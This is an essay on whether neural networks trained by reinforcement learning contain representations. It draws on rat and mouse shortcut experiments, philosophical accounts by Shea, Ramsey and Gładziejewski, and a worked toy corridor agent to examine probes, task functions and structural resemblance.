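# Judging whether neural networks trained by reinforcement learning contain representations

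## Explaining behaviour by inner representations, and networks trained by reward

Cognitive science studies how people, animals and machines perceive, learn and act. Much of it explains behaviour by inner states that stand for things in the world, usually called mental representations. On this kind of account, someone finds their way home along an unfamiliar street because something in their brain stands for the layout of the town and guides each turn. *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) describes a mental representation as an entity inside a cognitive system that stands for something else, often something outside the system.

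A representation in the full sense is an inner state that stands for something and that the system itself uses as standing for it. Tree rings meet only the first condition, because they track the tree's age but nothing in the tree uses them as a sign of age. They indicate age only to a forester.

Researchers now describe artificial neural networks in the same terms. Many of these networks were trained by reinforcement learning, which changes a network so that its actions bring more reward. Whether such a network contains representations in the sense that a rat's brain may is partly a philosophical question and partly an experimental one.

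### A blocked path and a short cut

Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946), in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, trained 56 rats to cross a circular table, enter an alley on the far side and follow a roundabout path with several right-angled turns to a food box. After four days every rat had made the full trip five times. On the fifth day the experimenters blocked the alley, removed the food box and set out new straight paths fanning out from the table, ten degrees apart. Of the 53 rats that chose a path, 19 (36 per cent) took the one that ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. If the rats had chosen at random among the twelve paths counted, four or five would have taken that one.

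The experiment was designed to challenge a rival theory, on which training gives an animal only a tendency to repeat the rewarded response. Tolman and colleagues saw that their own talk of "expecting food" might mean no more than this. If a rat counts as expecting food at a place whenever it runs down the path it learned, the expectation is just a habit. They therefore defined the term more strictly, so that a rat expects food at a place if, with the old path blocked and others open, it takes the one that points straight there. An inner map would explain that choice, but a habit of turning left out of the alley would not.

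*Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviewed 47 experiments with this kind of maze, including the original, and found that animals or people took the short cut more often than chance in only 17 per cent of them. The most common preference, in 32 per cent, was for paths next to the trained one. The obvious alternative explanation for the 1946 result is a lamp that stood behind the food, though rodents in the later experiments hardly ever ran towards a light. Duvelle and Grieves conclude that the maze on its own is a poor demonstration of map use, but that the wider theory of cognitive maps still holds because it rests on other evidence.

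A better case comes from mice. Xu, Girardi-Schappo and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice*, hid food in one of a hundred holes in a round arena and let each mouse in by the same door every time. The mice learned one food site, A, and then a different one, B. On the final trial, when both were empty, five of the eight mice ran to B and then across to A without returning to the door, a trip that had never earned them food. Krishnan and Cowan (2024), in *Building a cognitive map through self-motion*, point out that a mouse repeating memorised movements would have gone back to the entrance before going to A. The result is weakened because three of the five had sometimes run the same line in the opposite direction during training, so the line itself was new for only two mice.

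The same laboratory repeated the test with another eight mice but let them in by the opposite door. These mice made a systematic error, searching where B and then A would have been if they had entered by the usual door.

### Vehicle, content and consumer

*Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea, 2018) gives the standard vocabulary for explaining the short cut with an inner map. The vehicle is the physical state that represents something, the content is what it represents, and the consumer is the part of the system that uses the vehicle to produce behaviour.

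The best candidate for a vehicle in rats lies in the hippocampus, a region deep in the brain that contains place cells. These neurons fire when the animal is at a particular location. Richmond recounts in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* that their discovery in the 1970s gave Tolman's old idea of a map something to refer to. On Shea's account, the connections between cells matter as well as the firing of single cells. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, and when two of them do so, the content is that the two places are close together. The consumer is the later processing that uses these connections to pick out short routes.

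The consumer only has to react to the vehicle in a regular way, without understanding it. If it had to look up the meaning of each state before acting, it would need representations of its own, which would need explaining in the same way, without end. Shea's theory does not require a separate consumer, since a whole system can use its inner states, but the term is useful when one part of a system uses states held in another part.

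An explanation of behaviour is representational if it cites what inner states stand for and whether they are correct. Such an explanation does more than relabel causes, because it explains successful behaviour by correct representation and failure by misrepresentation. The mice at the opposite door, for example, had working legs and a working sense of distance, but they failed because an inner state placed the food at a certain distance and direction from the door, and the door had moved. In the mouse study, this explanation remains an inference from behaviour, because Xu and colleagues recorded no neurons and could only propose which cells might be the vehicle.

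People who study neural networks often fail to distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, written by a philosopher for researchers in AI interpretability (the attempt to explain how a network works by examining its insides), traces the confusion to the word "feature". One influential paper mostly uses the word for things inside the network, joined by weights, but occasionally for things in a picture, such as a cat's eyes and whiskers. Researchers who keep vehicle and content apart can ask separately what a network represents and which units or patterns of activation carry that content.

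### Learning from reward

Collins (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains the subject in terms of states, actions and rewards. At each moment an agent is in some state and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. In an invented example, the agent is in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with food in cell 4. The state is the cell the agent is in, and the agent can push right, push left or eat. Eating in cell 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and everything else gives 0.

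The agent's objective is to make its return as large as possible on average. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, an agent that starts in cell 1, pushes right three times and eats has a return of 0.9³, or about 0.73. An agent that goes back one cell along the way needs two extra steps, so its return is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Both agents eat the same meal, so the direct route has a higher return only because of discounting.

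A policy is the mapping from what the agent has observed to what it does. A value is an estimate of the return, either from a state, written V(s), or from taking a particular action in a state, written Q(s,a). For an agent that always takes the direct route, the true values of cells 1 to 4 are 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. An untrained agent does not have these numbers and must approach them through its errors. After each step it computes a prediction error:

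δ = r + γV(next state) − V(present state)

It then moves the old estimate a fraction of the way towards the new one. Suppose the agent's estimate is 0.5 for cell 3 and 1 for cell 4. A push right from cell 3 gives δ = 0 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate for cell 3 rises to 0.54. Over many runs, the estimates also rise for cells farther from the food. Other algorithms adjust the policy directly, without estimating values.

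A table with one entry per cell is enough for a corridor. In a large environment, the agent seldom meets the same state twice, and a table has no useful entry for a state the agent has never met. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Its Neuroscientific Implications* (Botvinick, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes how a neural network can replace the table. The network consists of units joined by connections, each with a strength called its weight. A unit multiplies the activity of each unit that feeds it by the weight between them, adds up the results, and passes on a non-linear function of the sum. The network takes observations as input and outputs values or probabilities for each action.

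Training changes the network's weights. The agent acts with some randomness, so that it tries things it would otherwise miss, and the reward that follows yields an error signal. Backpropagation then uses the chain rule of calculus to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect that signal. Every weight shifts slightly in the direction that improves the network's estimates or makes well-rewarded actions more frequent. TD-Gammon, a program from the early 1990s, learned backgammon this way by playing against itself. Its error signal was the difference between successive estimates of its chance of winning.

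The reward depends on what the agent does and doesn't specify what the network's hidden units should represent. If a unit comes to represent a place, that is a by-product of training the network to get reward, and researchers have to discover it.

Collins separates model-free from model-based methods. A model-free agent keeps only a running summary of how well things have gone, and adapts slowly when the environment changes. A model-based agent has a world model, an inner structure from which it can predict the effects of its actions, and some agents learn that model and plan with it. If the food is moved to cell 2 and both agents are told, the model-based one can work out at once that a single push from cell 1 now suffices, while the model-free one has to relearn its values by trial. These labels describe the method that a designer chose, so we cannot tell from them what a network trained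 by a model-free method has come to contain.

The other distinction is between feedforward and recurrent networks. In a feedforward network, activity runs once from input to output, so the same input always produces the same output. A recurrent network has loops that carry some of its activations from one time step to the next, and this recurrent state can preserve information about what happened earlier.

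### The corridor agent

The corridor agent is an invented example, small enough to show every number in it. It starts in cell 1 of the corridor and senses only its own pushes, not which cell it is in. A feedforward network could not solve this problem, because its input after the first push right is identical to its input after the third, so it would have to do the same thing in cell 2 as in cell 4. The corridor agent solves it with a single recurrent unit, h, which starts at 0.2, rises by 0.2 with each push right and falls by 0.2 with each push left. The agent pushes right when h is below 0.8, eats when h is 0.8 and pushes left when h is above 0.8.

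| Cell | Value of h | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | push right |
| 2 | 0.4 | push right |
| 3 | 0.6 | push right |
| 4 | 0.8 | eat |
| 5 | 1.0 | push left |

An ordinary run uses only the first four rows. The rule for cell 5 comes into play only if something drives h above 0.8.

Suppose that training by reward produced exactly this agent. We could call h the agent's representation of where it is. The vehicle would be the activation of one unit, the content would be the agent's cell, and the consumer would be the rule that turns h into an action. But we can also describe the agent fully without any of those words. A number goes up and down with the pushes, and at 0.8 the agent switches from pushing to eating. Is h a representation of place, or only a cause of behaviour that we find convenient to describe as one?

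Richmond gives some support to the sceptical side of that question. On this view, representational talk helps scientists apply the structure of a familiar domain to an unfamiliar mechanism. Historians understand the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek geared device, by treating its parts as standing for the sun and the moon, and this works whether or not the gears represent anything in a stricter sense. Talk of "place" might help us understand h in the same way. Shea holds that representation involves more than this. If vehicles are real parts of a system, a false one should cause further errors downstream that make sense in light of its content, without affecting anything that doesn't depend on it. We would have no reason to expect that pattern if representational talk were only a convenient description.

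The difference matters to anyone who interprets the inner states of an AI system. A common tool for this is the probe, a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. On ordinary runs, a probe could recover the corridor agent's cell from h without error. It could recover the number of steps taken or the distance left to the food equally well, because these quantities all change together on ordinary runs. If someone reports on this evidence that the agent "tracks its location", others may expect it to behave sensibly when conditions change, but the probe's accuracy on ordinary runs doesn't support that expectation.

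To judge whether h, or a unit in a far larger network, is a representation, we have to ask what function the state acquired in training, whether its values correspond to the environment, and whether behaviour depends on that correspondence. We also have to test whether the state still guides action when the thing it supposedly represents is unavailable, and determine exactly what it represents and when it is wrong. We can conclude that it is a representation only if explanations that don't need one fail.

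## Decide what would count as a representation

Whether unit h in the corridor agent represents the agent's position depends partly on how h works and partly on how much we require of a representation. Under the loosest standard, any inner state that correlates with something represents it, so h qualifies if a probe can read the agent's cell from it. h does not meet a much stricter standard, which requires that the agent be able to detect when h is wrong, because this agent has no way to do so.

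### The job description challenge

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey poses what he calls the job description challenge. As Gładziejewski (2015) recounts it in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, anyone who calls an inner structure a representation has to show how it does a representation's job inside the system, much as a map or a fuel gauge does its job for a driver. A biologist can meet a similar challenge about calling the heart a pump by showing how it moves blood. If a cognitive scientist can't show how an inner state serves as a representation, the explanation is an ordinary causal one and calling the state a representation adds nothing to it.

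Ramsey thinks that many of the states scientists call representations don't qualify. His main example is the receptor, or detector, a state that varies reliably with something in the world, such as a neuron that fires whenever a certain stimulus appears. Ramsey argues that a state like this is just a dependable link in a causal chain. *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)* (Lee and Calder, 2023) gives the example of a gun, where the state of the firing pin varies reliably with the position of the trigger. If reliable variation were enough to make the neuron a representation, the pin would be one too, but nobody explains the shot by saying that the pin represents the trigger.

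Ramsey later made the same complaint about neural networks, in a 2017 passage quoted in *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025). Machine learning researchers describe almost any state between a network's input and its output as a representation, and Ramsey calls the result "an utterly vacuous outlook".

The pushes change both the corridor agent's h and its position, and the two keep corresponding. The cell has no effect on h, so h is not a detector in the usual sense. But the challenge still applies to h, since someone could say that it merely counts pushes.

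### A car steered by a groove

Gładziejewski answers Ramsey by describing a mechanism in which one part actually functions as a representation. The mechanism must meet four conditions, illustrated by a toy car that Ramsey took from the philosopher Robert Cummins. The car has to get through an S-shaped track without sensing the walls. As it moves forward, a rudder inside it slides along an S-shaped groove and turns the steering wheel, which turns the front wheels. The groove is the representational vehicle, the steering wheel is the consumer, and the track is the thing represented.

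The structural resemblance condition says that relations among parts of the vehicle must match relations among parts of the thing represented. Gładziejewski uses a definition by Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie (2004). Let V be a set of objects with a set of relations R_V, and let O be another set of objects with relations R_O. The two systems resemble each other structurally if one mapping, f, pairs at least some of the objects in V with objects in O, and another, g, pairs at least some of the relations in R_V with relations in R_O. Both mappings must be one-to-one, and together they must preserve the relations. For a relation r between two objects a and b, this means:

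if a stands in relation r to b, then f(a) stands in relation g(r) to f(b).

In the corridor agent, V is the five values of h and O is the five cells. The mapping f pairs 0.2 with cell 1, 0.4 with cell 2, and so on. The mapping g pairs the relation "is 0.2 greater than" with the relation "is immediately to the right of". Since 0.6 is 0.2 greater than 0.4, cell 3 should be immediately to the right of cell 2, and it is. The other neighbouring pairs also match, so h satisfies the definition.

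This condition is easy to meet, because "at least some" allows very partial copies, and resemblances of this kind are everywhere. Gładziejewski therefore counts a resemblance only if the mechanism exploits it, meaning that a part does its job properly because the resemblance holds. We can check this in the car by bending the groove or changing the track. Either change destroys the match and makes the car hit a wall.

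The action-guidance condition requires a consumer that uses the vehicle. The consumer's success must depend on conditions outside the mechanism, but the consumer must have causal contact only with the vehicle. It must also need the resemblance in order to work properly. The steering wheel fits this description because the shape of the track determines which turns are correct, while only the rudder and groove determine which turns the wheel makes.

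A vehicle is weakly decouplable from its object if it can guide action while neither it nor its consumer is in causal contact with that object. The groove is weakly decouplable because the track never acts on the groove or the steering wheel, though the car as a whole is on the track. Strong decouplability requires that the vehicle can guide action while the whole system is out of contact with the object. Gładziejewski imagines a more elaborate car that carries a miniature car and a set of miniature tracks and grooves. Before setting off, it tries different grooves in the miniature car and keeps the one that works best. Gładziejewski requires only weak decouplability. The corridor agent meets this requirement because its rule for choosing actions responds to h and not to the corridor, but it uses h only while it is moving through the corridor.

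The error-detection condition comes from Mark Bickhard, who argued that no organism can step outside itself to compare its inner states with the world, but that it can register when an action has failed. Gładziejewski describes two ways to build this into the car. In one, sensors on the sides register bumps, and after a certain number the car stops and reruns its simulation to choose another groove. In the other, readings from the miniature car's distance sensors serve as predictions of the real sensors' readings, and a comparator stops the car if the two differ too much. The part that registers the error can be a reliable switch that doesn't itself represent anything.

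The corridor agent has no such switch. Suppose someone moves it from cell 4 back to cell 3 just as h reaches 0.8. It eats in an empty cell and gets no reward. Eating doesn't change h, so the agent keeps eating indefinitely.

That failure does not prove that h isn't a representation. Gładziejewski offers the four conditions as jointly sufficient, because anything that meets them all works enough like a map to count as a representation. They are not individually necessary, because the concept of representation is probably built around typical examples rather than a strict definition. Lee and Calder treat the four as necessary specifically for structural representation, and leave open that a state might represent in some other way.

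### Accounts with fewer conditions

Shea bases his account of representation on task functions. A task function is an outcome that a system reaches robustly, across a range of inputs and circumstances, and that some process has stabilised because of its consequences. Natural selection can stabilise outcomes in this way, and so can learning with feedback, so a network trained by reward might have task functions. An inner state represents something if it bears a relation to the world that the system exploits in performing a task function. The relation may be a structural correspondence, as with the groove, or a plain correlation.

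So on Shea's account, a detector can represent if its correlation with the world helps explain how the system succeeds at its task. Shea and Ramsey disagree here. The firing pin would probably still not count as a representation, since a gun doesn't adjust its behavior to reach the same outcome in different circumstances.

Jacqueline Harding (2023) proposed a shorter test, written with language-processing networks in mind. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the network uses that information to perform its task, and if the pattern could misrepresent the property. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Harding closely connects probes with the old philosophical idea that smoke carries information about fire. A successful probe is good evidence that a pattern meets the first condition.

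A correlation between a network's activations and some piece of information is poor evidence that the network uses that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, warns that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later computation accesses. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the general problem as a reliance on what activity correlates with upstream, when use depends on the activity's downstream effects. To learn whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and observe the effect on behaviour.

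Yetman gives the information condition a precise form. If R is the inner state and z the thing it may represent, the mutual information between them is

I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R|z)

where H(R) is the entropy of R, the average surprise at finding out its value, and H(R|z) is the surprise that remains once z is known. On an ordinary run, the corridor agent spends one step in each of cells 1 to 4. If we pick a step at random, h has four equally likely values, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing the cell removes all of that uncertainty, so h carries 2 bits of information about the cell. It also carries 2 bits about the number of pushes so far. The measure can't tell us which of the two h represents.

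Yetman therefore adds that the system must be able to exploit the information, that exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to z, and that R must play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Robust behaviour need not be successful. Yetman imagines someone who lines up a map of Toronto backwards and reliably gets lost. Because the map is still a map, Yetman thinks Shea is wrong to tie representation to success.

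The example is less persuasive for inner states. Mapmakers and their conventions determine what a map of Toronto shows, however badly someone uses it. Nobody designed h to show anything, so if an agent used h as though its values ran from right to left, we would have as much reason to say that h represents the cells in reverse order as to say that the agent misreads it. Success at the task is some of the best evidence we have for choosing between such interpretations.

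The accounts differ most over absent objects and errors:

| Account | Relation to the world | Use | Absence of the object | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gładziejewski | Structural resemblance | A consumer's success depends on the resemblance | At least weak decouplability | The system can detect it |
| Shea | Correlation or structural correspondence | The system exploits the relation in performing a task function | No requirement | The state can be wrong, whether or not the system notices |
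| Harding | Information | The network uses the information in its task | No requirement | The state could misrepresent |
| Yetman | Mutual information above zero | Exploiting the information enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal role in it | No requirement | No separate condition |

### Keys, thermostats and maps

The heights of a key's ridges match the positions of the pins in its lock, and the key opens the door only because they match. Gładziejewski takes this example from an objection by Tonneau (2012) and agrees that the key doesn't represent the lock. Resemblance, and success that depends on it, therefore can't be enough for representation by themselves. The key lacks decouplability, because it opens the door only by touching the lock. If a locksmith used the key as a pattern for building a second lock, with the first one nowhere near, it would be more natural to say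 that the key stood in for the first lock.

Detectors are harder to exclude. Lee and Calder discuss an argument by Facchin (2021) that every detector exploits some structural resemblance. The metal strip in a thermostat bends further as the room gets warmer, so the order of its bends over time matches the order of the temperatures, and the thermostat works only because of this match. Facchin adds that some detectors are also decouplable and sensitive to error. If detectors can't meet the job description challenge and some satisfy all four conditions, the conditions are not sufficient.

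One could add a fifth condition, but Lee and Calder admit that nobody has a good candidate. They prefer other replies. Perhaps the conditions need finer detail, since the match between a strip and a temperature is much weaker than the match that lets an animal plan a route. Or perhaps we should accept that the unusual detectors in Facchin's examples do represent. Accepting this would not weaken the conditions much, because a single neuron that fires at a stimulus would still fail to meet them.

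Researchers disagree about whether detectors and structural representations differ in kind. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, say that they do, and that structural similarity is a "fuel of success" for the system that exploits it. Maley, in *Structural and Analog Representation*, starts instead with an account of simple analog devices such as liquid thermometers and extends it to maps. Lee and Calder also report that Rutar and colleagues (2022) treat structural similarity as a matter of degree, depending on how fine-grained the inner states are and how many relations the system can exploit.

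The case for a difference of degree is stronger as far as resemblance goes. A warning light with two states preserves a single contrast, a thermometer preserves an order, and a street map preserves distances and directions, with no obvious point in this series at which representation begins. But a detector, unlike a map, also depends on its object from moment to moment, and this dependence can vary independently of how rich the resemblance is. A good thermometer distinguishes far more values than the unit h, which has only five in a row, yet the temperature has to keep acting on the thermometer, while the cell never acts on h. Saying which relations a state preserves, and whether it still works without its object, is more informative than arguing over whether it is "really" a detector.

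Error detection may be too strong a requirement. Gładziejewski accepts that the account is restrictive but replies that at least two theories in cognitive science satisfy it. One is Rick Grush's theory that the brain runs inner emulators of the body and the world. The other is predictive coding, on which the brain constantly compares incoming signals with its own predictions. But Gładziejewski also says that the plain groove car misrepresents when it enters an S-shaped track that its groove doesn't match, even though the car can't detect the mistake. If that is right, a state can be false without the system being able to detect the error.

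Networks trained by reward give a further reason to doubt that representation requires error detection. During training, a prediction error can indicate that an action turned out worse than expected. Engineers may later freeze the weights and switch off the error signal, but the network still computes the same activations and acts on them in the same way. It would be strange if its inner states then stopped representing anything. Error detection is better treated as a sign of a more sophisticated representation.

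### Models picked out by their content

Philosophers commonly hold that a model is a structural representation, which means that its format makes it a model. Recent work in artificial intelligence suggests a competing view, in which models differ from other representations in their content.

A model-based learning program for the corridor might store a list of entries such as "2, right, 3", each giving a cell, an action and the cell that follows. To plan, the program looks up one entry after another until it finds a route to the food. The entries could be stored in any order in memory, and the numerals look nothing like cells. On the content view, the list is a model because its entries represent what each action would lead to. A defender of the format view can answer that the entries, linked by the cell numbers they share, still form a chain that mirrors the corridor.

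That is a fair answer for the list, but the two views differ on h. The values of h mirror the order of the cells, so h has the right format. Its content, if it has any, is only the agent's current location. The agent can't use h to find out what a push would do without pushing. On the content view, then, h could represent place and still not be a world model. This view fits what people usually want to know when they ask whether a network has a world model, which is whether it can predict the effects of actions, and finding a map-like pattern of activations doesn't show whether it can.

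### What researchers mean by the word

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation. In the least restrictive usage, common in machine learning, any inner state that carries information about something represents it. By this standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. This usage is convenient for studying the mathematical properties of a network's layers, but it can't account for misrepresentation. Someone wearing glasses that flip the image reaches to the wrong side of an object because their visual system misrepresents the object's location, while still carrying as much information about it as before.

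A stricter usage requires information that is relevant to the system's goals, in a format that a later stage could read. The signals leaving the retina contain information about which object a person is looking at, but it is too tangled for a simple decoder to extract. Researchers often test for a usable format by training a linear probe. Baker and colleagues point out that this involves assumptions about what the system needs and what it can decode, and that information can be usable even if the system never uses it.

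Philosophers and some neuroscientists care most about the usage that requires the state to affect what the system does. Many neurons respond to the direction of moving dots, but neuroscientists say that one particular area represents the direction partly because interfering with that area changes a monkey's judgement about it. Baker and colleagues don't rank these usages, since each suits a different kind of research. Confusion arises when a researcher demonstrates a representation in one sense and readers assume another.

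Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, surveyed researchers. They sent 14,338 recruitment emails and advertised the survey online, and 736 people completed it. The analysis covers only the psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers among them, and leaves out some of those for reasons such as being unable to say what the study was about. Participants read short descriptions of experiments in which part of the brain responded to pictures of faces. On a seven-point scale, they rated six descriptions of the response: that it represented the stimulus, was about it, identified it, carried information about it, responded to it or processed it.

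On average, the neuroscientists and psychologists surveyed neither agreed nor disagreed that the brain activity they were asked about represented its stimulus, although a large majority said elsewhere in the survey that cognition involves representations. Their answers clustered around the middle of the scale rather than splitting into two opposed camps. They were more willing to say that the activity responded to the stimulus, processed it or carried information about it.

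Favela and Machery also varied the descriptions. It made little difference whether the response came from one neuron or a whole brain area. Psychologists were more willing to speak of representation when the area responded only to faces than when it also responded to houses, but there was no clear effect among neuroscientists. Telling participants that the area belonged to a larger network for recognising faces had no detectable effect on whether they called its activity a representation. When an area that normally responded to faces responded once to a house, both groups tended to deny that it had misrepresented anything.

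Favela and Machery suggest that the concept is imprecise and that scientists might have to reform it or drop it. Richmond (2023), in a commentary on the survey, replies that this is premature, because a concept can be useful in science without sorting brain activity neatly into representations and everything else. The middling answers may also have been sensible, because a correlation between brain activity and faces satisfies only part of each of the philosophical accounts above. It is harder to explain why participants were indifferent to function, since those accounts also require the rest of the system to use the activity. Still, the participants learned only that the area was part of a network, not what happened when it stopped working.

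### Conditions for a network trained by reward

"Representation" has no settled use, so anyone who judges whether a trained network contains representations should say which conditions they are applying. It makes sense to borrow from more than one account. Shea's task functions are needed because training can give a network's state a function, and we can't say what would count as performing it badly unless we know what it is. Structural resemblance is worth requiring, even though Shea accepts correlation, because it commits us to a definite mapping whose relations we can check one at a time, while a successful probe may fit several contents equally well.

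The behaviour must also depend on that resemblance. We can test this by changing the state and seeing whether the agent acts as it would if the new content were true. We should require weak decouplability, because it distinguishes a stand-in from a link in a causal chain, and report strong decouplability where it occurs. The state must be capable of being wrong, but the network needn't be able to detect the error. Even if a state meets these criteria, we still have to rule out simpler explanations that might account for the behaviour equally well without mentioning representations.

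A state that passes all these tests would count as a representation for Shea, Harding and Yetman, and would meet every condition on Gładziejewski's list except perhaps error detection. If it passes only some, a narrower description is safer, such as "carries information about the cell". The unit h already has the resemblance and the weak decouplability, but we don't yet know whether training gave it the function of standing for the agent's cell or only of counting pushes.

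## Establish what training gave the state the job of doing

Most theories of representation rely on functions, because a state with no function can't be wrong. If someone moves the corridor agent and it then eats in an empty cell, nothing has gone wrong physically, since h rose with each push as it always does. The reading of 0.8 is a mistake only if the agent was supposed to eat food and h was supposed to help it do so.

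Shea illustrates this with two imaginary machines that came together by accident. One reliably catches moving objects, and the other reliably reaches a little to one side, so that objects glance off the edge of its hand. If success meant doing what a machine is disposed to do, both would be succeeding, and the machine that reaches to one side would be making a mistake whenever it caught something. Damage that made the catcher miss would not cause any failures, because it would also change what counted as success. To say that a machine gets something wrong, we need a standard that doesn't come from its present dispositions, and many philosophers look for that standard in its past.

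### Where functions come from

The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing has the function of producing an effect if it produces that effect and is there because it does. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping blood is their function. But this definition is too broad. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons everyone who comes to repair it, but poisoning people isn't the leak's function.

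Shea narrows the idea to natural selection, learning from feedback, and the survival of an individual organism, three processes by which the past effects of an outcome make it more likely to happen again. All three apply to a chickadee that returns to food it has hidden. Its ancestors left more offspring because they recovered their food, finding food has reinforced the bird's own searching, and without food it would have starved. Learning can also produce a new function without the other two processes, as when a rat learns to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its brain, even though pressing it doesn't help the rat survive or reproduce.

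On Shea's definition, an output F of a system S is a task function if and only if "F is a robust outcome function of S" and either "F is a stabilized function of S" or "S has been intentionally designed to produce F". An outcome is robust if the system reaches it across a range of inputs and circumstances. It is stabilised if one of the three processes has systematically contributed to it, so a single lucky accident doesn't count.

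Design needs a separate clause because people can build things that no feedback would reinforce, such as a robot that finds a power source and uses the energy to blow itself up. A function that comes from design depends on what the designer intended, so it can't explain how anything comes to have content in the first place.

Shea objects to defining functions by what would benefit the system from now on, because almost any output would be beneficial in some circumstances, so every system would have far too many functions. Past benefits can also explain why a system does something today, which future benefits can't.

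### What reward training selects

Natural selection acts on a population of organisms, some of which leave more offspring than others, while reward training usually changes the weights of a single network. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, compares the network to the population, and the network's weights and behavioural dispositions to inherited traits. Feedback from the environment determines which of them last. The analogy is imperfect, but in both cases a feature persists because of the effects it had earlier.

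The corridor agent shows how this could happen. During training it sometimes pushes at random. When no random pushes occur, it gets a return of 0.73, the same as a network that has learned a fixed sequence of pushing right three times and then eating. But if a random push left replaces the second push right, the fixed-sequence network goes from cell 1 to cell 2, back to cell 1 and on to cell 2, where it eats and gets no reward. In the corridor agent, the push left makes h drop back to 0.2, so the agent pushes right three more times before it eats, for a return of 0.59. Weights that make h rise and fall with the agent's movements therefore earn more reward on average, and training shifts the network towards them.

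These recoveries also make the outcome somewhat robust, since the agent reaches the food after different sequences of pushes. But it is only slightly robust, because the agent always starts in cell 1 and can't adjust if someone moves it. A network trained from many starting points would meet Shea's first condition much more clearly. Shea accepts that robustness comes in degrees, and thinks a function explains more when the outcome is more robust.

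Some changes in the weights result from rewards only indirectly. A push right from cell 3 brings no reward, and the estimate for that cell rises only because cell 4 already has a high value. Cell 4 got that value from meals on previous runs, so those meals explain the change.

Task functions in Shea's sense belong to the outputs of a whole system, not to its parts. Training gives the corridor agent the function of eating food, and h has a job only because it helps explain how the agent does that. A second unit that rose and fell with h but had no effect on the agent's actions would have no job, even if a probe could read the cell from it accurately.

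### Keeping place or counting pushes

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies Shea's theory to neural networks. On this approach, what counts as success depends on which factor drove the changes in training. Williams compares this to frogs, which kept the habit of snapping at small dark flying things because those things were usually flies, or usually nourishing. A frog that catches something small and dark that isn't food has therefore failed.

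The number of pushes affected the corridor agent's reward only by affecting which cell the agent was in. If a push had failed to move the agent, h would have reached 0.8 in cell 3, and the agent would have eaten there and got nothing. This suggests h's job is to keep track of the cell. If the reward had instead been for eating after three more pushes right than left, wherever the agent was, training could have produced exactly the same weights, but h's job would have been to count pushes right minus pushes left.

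### The reward as written and the reward as paid

A reward function may not match what the programmer who wrote it wants. Suppose the programmer means to reward eating in cell 4 but types a 2 by mistake, and training produces an agent that makes one push and eats in cell 2. The agent's task function is to eat in cell 2, because that is what raised its reward. Eating in cell 4 is not a task function, even though the programmer intended it, because Shea's definition requires an intended outcome to be robust as well, and this agent never eats in cell 4.

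Parts of the written rule may also have no effect. If the rule assigned a reward of 10 to eating in cell 5, but the agent never tried eating there during training, that part of the rule changed no weights and gave the agent no function. The function depends on the outcomes that were actually rewarded.

Even if the learning rule responds only to the reward number, Shea's treatment of animal learning suggests that increasing that number is not the agent's only function. A rat in a tank of water learns to swim to a submerged platform because it is unpleasant to keep swimming. Shea takes reaching the platform as the function and the unpleasantness as the feedback that explains how it became the function. Likewise, the corridor agent's function is eating food, and the reward of 1 is the feedback. This answer works less well when two outcomes always earned reward together, as can happen with agents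 that learn an unintended goal, because the training history may not favour either outcome.

A network keeps its functions when engineers freeze its weights after training. Butlin argues that a frozen system is still an agent, because its outputs still result from the learning it went through. The same reasoning applies to its functions, which depend on how its dispositions arose. If someone moves the food to cell 2 after training, the frozen agent will keep trying to eat in cell 4 and failing. On Shea's account, a system can still have a task function that it can no longer perform.

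### Whether the trained network is an agent

Butlin is mainly concerned with agency and starts from a theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske. For Dretske, an output is an action if an inner state of the system correlates with some feature of the environment, the system learns to produce the output when it is in that state, and it learns this partly because of the correlation. When a bird learns to peck at red pellets, its pecking meets these conditions because a state of its visual system that correlates with red pellets comes to cause the pecking.

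Butlin objects that an ordinary image classifier also meets these conditions. AlexNet, a network from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories by supervised learning, in which each training picture comes with its correct label. Because certain patterns of activation correlated with pictures of pandas, training made them cause the answer "panda". Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue any goal.

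In Butlin's view, AlexNet's training does not respond to instrumental value, meaning what an output makes possible later. Its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and the feedback gives the right answer for each picture separately. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, an action affects the situations that follow. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games at a human level, had to learn moves that scored nothing themselves but led to positions from which it could score. Likewise, the corridor agent's first push right earns nothing and is worth making only because of where it leads.

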